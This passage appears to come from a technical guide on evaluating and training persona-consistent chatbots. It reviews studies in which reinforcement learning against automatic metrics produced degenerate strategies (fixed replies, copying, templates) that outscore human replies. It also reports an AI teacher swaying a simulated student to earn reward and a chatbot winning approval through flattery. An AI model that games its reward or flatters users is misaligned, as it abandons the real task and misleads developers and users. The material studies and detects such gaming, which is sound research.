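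In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) measured the effect of changing the raters. Using the 400 student conversations from their earlier study, they compared ratings from the students who had chatted with the bots to ratings from three groups who only read the conversations: other students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers. Groups' agreement on the engagingness of single conversations ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 on Krippendorff's alpha.

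The groups agreed more closely on which chatbots were better and by how much. When raters scored each conversation on a scale, the gap between two chatbots rarely differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations between groups other than the developers. The gaps in the developers' ratings often differed from those of the other groups by more than 0.4. Only three developers took part, but they consistently saw larger differences between chatbots than the other groups did, so they are a poor substitute for ordinary users.

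Even a difference of 0.2 standard deviations matters for a non-inferiority test. In the ratings collected by Kim and colleagues, it would be about 0.09 points, nearly twice the margin of 0.05, so a method could pass with one group of raters and fail with another. Side-by-side choices varied more between groups than ratings did, a drawback to weigh against their greater sensitivity in the tests by See and colleagues. For consistency, the two groups of outside raters, students and crowdworkers, gave the most similar results. Finch and colleagues recommend outside raters for such relatively objective qualities, but the person who had the conversation can better judge whether it was enjoyable.

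Careless raters make a developer's claim easier to support in a non-inferiority test, whereas in an ordinary test they make it harder. Axelsson makes the same point about badly delivered treatments. If the true loss is 0.08 points and 40% of the ratings are random clicks, the expected measured loss shrinks to 0.048, just inside a margin of 0.05. Including a deliberately bland bot among the chatbots guards against this. If the raters don't score it clearly lower on engagingness, they would probably have missed a loss in the new version too.

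## Using a consistency metric as a training reward

Developers can use a consistency metric to train a chatbot as well as to evaluate one. In *reinforcement learning*, the chatbot writes replies, the metric scores them, and the training algorithm uses each score as a *reward*, making high-scoring replies more likely. Over thousands of rounds, even a small flaw in the metric can greatly change how the chatbot replies.

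Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are empty, and empty replies score slightly better than specific ones because they never contradict anything. If each round of training raises the odds of an empty reply by 1%, half of the chatbot's replies will be empty after about 460 rounds, and 99.5% will be after 1,000. An evaluator who tested the original chatbot would have found the metric's flaw almost harmless because so few replies were empty.

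Training can also expose weaknesses in the metric that evaluators didn't think to write bots to test, because the training algorithm reinforces any reply that scores well.

### What training finds

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) used this property to test metrics. They trained the chatbot Blenderbot to maximise each of six automatic metrics on three datasets, including PersonaChat. For each metric and dataset, they did ten runs of 7,500 updates and kept the best. The metrics rate the general quality of a reply in its conversation, not its consistency, but a consistency metric would serve as a reward in the same way.

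On PersonaChat, the training usually ended with the model giving a fixed reply, copying the conversation, or filling a fixed template with words from the conversation.

| Metric | What it rewards | Strategy found | Score of the strategy | Human replies | Blenderbot before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR Ret | Looking like the real next reply | "I love music", with a question about music | 0.977 | 0.927 | 0.847 |
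| USR MLM | Predictable wording | "i am a stay at home mom", with worries about her future | 0.852 | 0.267 | 0.185 |
| USR Full | A combination of the two above | Copying the conversation | 7.542 | 7.512 | 6.797 |
| ATT | Looking human-written | Exclamation marks, numbers and swear words | 0.813 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| MAUDE | Looking like a real reply | Questions about work and free time | 0.933 | 0.951 | 0.844 |
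| BLM | High probability under Blenderbot's own language model | "that sounds like a lot of fun", with a question about hobbies | 0.250 | 0.153 | 0.070 |

Across the three datasets, the strategies outscored human replies in 15 of 18 cases and the original Blenderbot in 17. When a speaker introduced themselves as a musician with a big dream, the line about the stay-at-home mother scored 0.885. If the chatbot's persona had been a stay-at-home mother, the same line would have restated that persona, and a consistency judge would have passed it every time.

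Agreement with human ratings did little to protect a metric from being gamed. On PersonaChat, USR Ret and USR Full had the highest correlations with crowdworkers' ratings, at 0.61 and 0.59, yet training still produced strategies that scored higher than human replies on both metrics.

However, training does not search thoroughly for high-scoring replies. Copying the conversation word for word scores 8.933 on USR Full, far above the 7.542 that training reached. A metric may therefore be easy to fool even if training doesn't find a way to exploit it, so it makes sense to test it with hand-written bots too.

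### Training simulated people to be consistent

Abdulhai and colleagues used prompt-to-line consistency as a reward to train simulated people. They did this partly because, in an earlier attempt to train AI teachers, the teacher could easily persuade the simulated student to adopt a learning style that was simpler to teach, and so earn its reward without teaching any better.

The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters separately for three roles: a conversation partner, a student and a therapy patient. The model first learned to imitate about 39,000 lines of dialogue by three small models, including Llama. They then used reinforcement learning, with a larger Llama model judging each line. For comparison, they also tried KTO, which learns from lines labelled as good or bad.

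| Role | Untrained | Imitation only | Imitation, then KTO | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The paper reports relative gains of 58.5%, 20.6% and 37.6% over the untrained scores, or 36, 17 and 25 percentage points. For the conversation partner, imitation produced almost the whole gain, and the consistency reward added only 0.001. The reward clearly improved the scores of the student and the patient, and it also helped the patient stay in character for longer. Over 60 lines, the trained patient scored 0.88 and the untrained one 0.57.

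Oddly, the conversation partner became more consistent than any of the three models it imitated. This may be because a model that learns from several speakers tends to favour lines that any of them might say, which is also what made early chatbots bland. Measuring the variety of its replies before and after the imitation training would have tested this.

The reward could not have detected a loss of variety, because the judge evaluated each line without the conversation. In one of the paper's sample conversations, which has a perfect score of 1.0, a student called Anaís talks to a chef and mentions bridging cultural gaps in three of her five replies. She begins two replies by thanking him for his interest in her story, and she never asks him anything.

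In another sample, a woman from West Virginia repeats the other speaker's sentence about finding solace in the parks of Duluth three times, almost word for word. The judge rejects the lines only because the woman doesn't live near Duluth. If the sentence had named her own town, the judge would probably have accepted it each time.

The judge also made errors that training could exploit. In a sample conversation with a student, its explanations describe all five of the student's lines as fitting the assigned learning style. Yet for three lines it answered "YES", which under its instructions means the line contradicts the background, so the conversation scored 0.4. A model could earn more reward here by finding phrasings that the judge labels correctly, without becoming more consistent.

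### What the experiment measured besides consistency

The appendix reports engagement and informativeness scores for the trained model, based on GPT-4o-mini's ratings of ten conversations per role. Engagement was 84% for the conversation partner, 80% for the student and 50% for the patient. Informativeness was 72%, 55% and 35%, respectively. Abdulhai and colleagues didn't report the same ratings for the untrained model, so we can't tell whether training raised or lowered them. The patient's low scores are also hard to interpret, since a depressed patient may well be less engaging and informative than someone making small talk.

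A second check used AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow single instructions, to compare the model before and after training. The length-adjusted win rate was 22.9% before and 22.5% after. Training therefore did little harm to the model's general ability, but the test includes no personas or long conversations.

The researchers suspected a trade-off between richness and stability after comparing untrained models. In the appendix, they attribute Llama's lower consistency to its dialogue being much more diverse than Mistral's, again based on reading the conversations. If they are right, rewarding consistency could push Llama towards Mistral's narrower style. But the trade-off can't fully explain the differences in consistency, because two larger untrained models scored 0.97 and 0.99 in open-ended conversation, though only 0.64 and 0.46 as patients.

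Their warning that the metric may penalise justified changes also matters more in training. A patient who makes believable progress in therapy only loses a few points in an evaluation, but a model trained on the metric learns not to make progress. The trained patient's adaptivity rating was only 40%, which fits this concern, although there is again no baseline to compare it with.

### Why the trained model avoided questions

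In *PICon*, the interrogation test described earlier, this model rarely contradicted itself but gave a substantive answer in only a fifth of its turns. Kim and colleagues note that the two lowest-scoring groups were both fine-tuned models, while the best three relied on prompts or retrieved text. But all the prompted groups used Gemini 3 Flash, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the underlying model.

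The base model is probably not the only cause. Llama-8B can follow simple instructions, and the AlpacaEval result suggests that the trained version still could. A question about someone's year of birth is much easier than most of that test. But a 50-turn interview in character may cause problems that single instructions don't.

Training is a plausible cause because the reward never depended on the question, so a line about the character's own life would pass whether or not it was an answer. The model seems to have ignored the questions rather than learned one safe answer. When *PICon* repeated its background questions, the model gave a matching answer only 14% of the time, whereas a bot with one fixed reply would score 100%. OpenCharacter, which learned from synthetic persona dialogues, answered even fewer questions, so imitation may be enough to cause the problem.

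The style of questioning could also have contributed. The training conversations were friendly chats in which both speakers shared stories, and each line had to be short. *PICon*'s questioner gives orders such as "State the..." or "Name the..." and keeps asking for more detail. When asked to confirm claims after a web search, the trained model rejected 69% of them, while people rejected 18%, which could mean that the model misinterpreted the requests.

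The most likely explanation is a combination, in which training on one kind of conversation left the model unable to handle another. Researchers could test this by interviewing the same ten personas with the untrained, imitation-only and fully trained models, using both friendly questions and *PICon*'s usual ones.

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The untrained model already avoids both kinds of question | Base model |
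| The share of answers first falls after imitation | Training dialogues |
| The share of answers first falls after reinforcement learning | Consistency reward |
| All three versions answer friendly questions but not *PICon*'s | Unfamiliar questioning |
| Only the trained versions have trouble with *PICon*'s questions | Training that was too narrow |

Kim and colleagues report costs of $0.54 to $1.59 per persona, so the comparison's 60 interviews would cost less than $100. A fourth version, trained for just as long with a reward for answering the question, could help separate the effect of the consistency reward from that of reinforcement learning in general.

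### Penalties and reranking

One common safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model, original model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' reply probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a given conversation, the best possible solution gives each reply y a probability proportional to

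p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β),

where p₀(y) is its original probability and R(y) is its reward. With a yes-or-no judge, all replies that pass gain by the same factor, so their probabilities relative to one another stay the same. Without the penalty, a chatbot that always gives one passing reply is as good as one that gives many.

*Reranking* uses the metric without training the chatbot. The chatbot writes several replies, and the metric is used to choose among them. In the simplest version, the chatbot keeps writing until a reply passes. If 20% of its replies are bland and always pass, while 60% of its specific replies pass, this raises the share of bland replies from 20% to about 29%.

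| Kind of reply | Original | Penalty with β = 0.5 | Reranking | One possible result without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 20% | 28% | 29% | 100% |
| Specific, passes | 48% | 66% | 71% | 0% |
| Specific, fails | 32% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Consistency score | 68% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Both safeguards prevent a total collapse, but the share of bland replies still rises by about two-fifths or more because bland replies never fail the consistency check. These figures are for an ideal solution, which real training only approximates.

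A penalty for drifting from the original model also preserves that model's faults. If imitation has already made the original repetitive, the penalty will help to keep the trained model repetitive. The method that Deriu and colleagues describe has no such penalty. Abdulhai and colleagues report no comparison of training with and without one, so we can't tell from their results how much it would have helped.

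The best evidence on both consistency and engagingness comes from tests of the imaginary-listener method, which leaves the model unchanged. The method raised consistency without measurably reducing engagingness.

Training directly against bad replies has had more mixed results. KTO lowered the student's consistency from 0.83 after imitation to 0.59, and the patient's from 0.56 to 0.34. The subtraction method for document-based chatbots, described earlier, made replies better supported but less connected with the other speaker. Neither method labelled bland replies as bad. A developer who trains against contradictions could include empty and repeated replies among the bad examples.

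### Adding a second reward

Adding a specificity requirement to the reward can correct the metric's bias toward bland replies. In the example above, suppose a reply earns the reward only if it passes the consistency judge and responds to the last message in a way that would not fit most other messages. If the bland replies now earn nothing and the specific ones score as before, the same penalty reduces the bland share to 5% instead of raising it to 28%. Applying this rule requires giving the judge the conversation.

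Combining several consistency metrics would not have the same effect. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest training on all three of theirs, but a bot that gives empty replies can score perfectly on line-to-line consistency, and also on Q&A consistency if it takes its answers from its persona. Adding those two rewards could still favor bland replies.

Mehri and colleagues propose combining metrics based on the preceding conversation with metrics based on the user's reaction. A reward could, for example, include whether the user's next message shows interest. This measures engagingness more directly than word rarity does, but a chatbot can also get a warm reaction through flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

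*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) trained video-game characters with a game reward and two other terms, one to make each character's persona recognisable from its behaviour and one to make different characters behave differently. Without the recognisability term, the game reward rose slightly in one setting while accuracy at identifying the persona fell by 15.3 percentage points, so anyone tracking only the game reward would have thought training was going well.

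Removing the diversity term reduced the difference between the characters' behaviour from 5.87 to 0.39 in one setting and from 5.40 to 0.48 in another. In a harder setting with unfamiliar personas, removing it made no clear difference to identification. These results come from actions in a game rather than conversations, but the terms in a chatbot's reward also need to be measured separately, because a high total can hide the loss of one quality.

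The weight on each reward term also matters. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, too much weight on the persona ruined fluency. *Character-R1* (2026) uses several checkable rewards for role-play and reports gains, especially in knowledge, persona and memory, but these don't show that people enjoy the conversations more.

Training for something unrelated to personas can also make characters more generic. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) tries to prevent this when a model learns from tasks whose answers a program can check. It had the best average score of the training methods compared on PersonaGym, a role-play benchmark. The benchmark's consistency score penalises a model that slips back into sounding like a generic assistant, which is one form of blandness. But the other four scores cover expected actions, the justification of actions, linguistic habits and toxicity, so a character could do well while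 repeating itself.

Whatever the combination, the developer should score the five simple bots with the complete reward before training starts. If any of them scores as well as a good chatbot, training is likely to push the model towards that bot's behaviour.

### What to log at each checkpoint

Developers normally save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model at intervals during training. At each one, the model should answer the same few hundred test messages and hold some full conversations, and the developer should log

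- the reward, and the consistency score from a judge not used in training
- the share of replies that are identical to the most common one
- *lexical variety*, which is distinct-1 calculated over all the replies together
- overlap with the other speaker's messages and, separately, with the persona
- the average uncertainty of the model about its next word (its entropy)
- the share of questions it answers, checkable statements per reply, and contradictions per statement
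- engagingness compared with the original model, as rated by people at a few checkpoints.

The combination of changes indicates what is going wrong.

| Reward rises while... | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The most common reply becomes more frequent and entropy falls | Fixed reply |
| Overlap with the other speaker rises | Copying |
| Overlap with the persona rises and fewer questions get answers | Persona restating |
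| Lexical variety falls, but few replies are identical | Template |
| Checkable statements fall and contradictions per statement stay the same | Empty replies |
| The score from the separate judge stays the same | Exploiting the training judge |

Deriu and colleagues used similar measures to classify their strategies automatically. They counted a strategy as a fixed reply if one reply made up more than 70% of the output, and as copying if the average BLEU score, a measure of shared word sequences, was above 0.2. They counted it as a template if the most common reply made up less than 10% of the output, lexical variety was below 0.15, and vocabulary overlap with the conversation was above 0.05.

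These rules identified the strategy in 13 of 18 cases. In one failure, the model produced the same few tokens in different orders, so its most common reply made up only 14% of the output even though its lexical variety was close to zero. In another, the most common reply made up 1%. The thresholds also describe models that have already collapsed, so steady changes from the first checkpoint are a better early warning. Lexical variety is comparable across checkpoints only if each one produces about the same number of words.

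In the run that Deriu and colleagues plotted, the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92 as the most common reply went from almost 0% of the output to 94%. The model's language-model loss, which they interpret as its uncertainty about its own words, fell from about 4 to 0.5. Partway through, the loss rose again and the common reply became less frequent, apparently because the model was switching strategies. A single checkpoint where the common reply is less frequent therefore does not show that the model has recovered.

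The share of questions answered would have revealed the problem that *PICon* found, but a count of repeated replies probably would not have, because that model gave different answers to the same question. If that share falls while the reward rises, the developer should stop the run, read a sample of replies, and return to the last checkpoint before the fall. The developer must then change the reward before resuming training, because the same reward would probably lead to the same replies.
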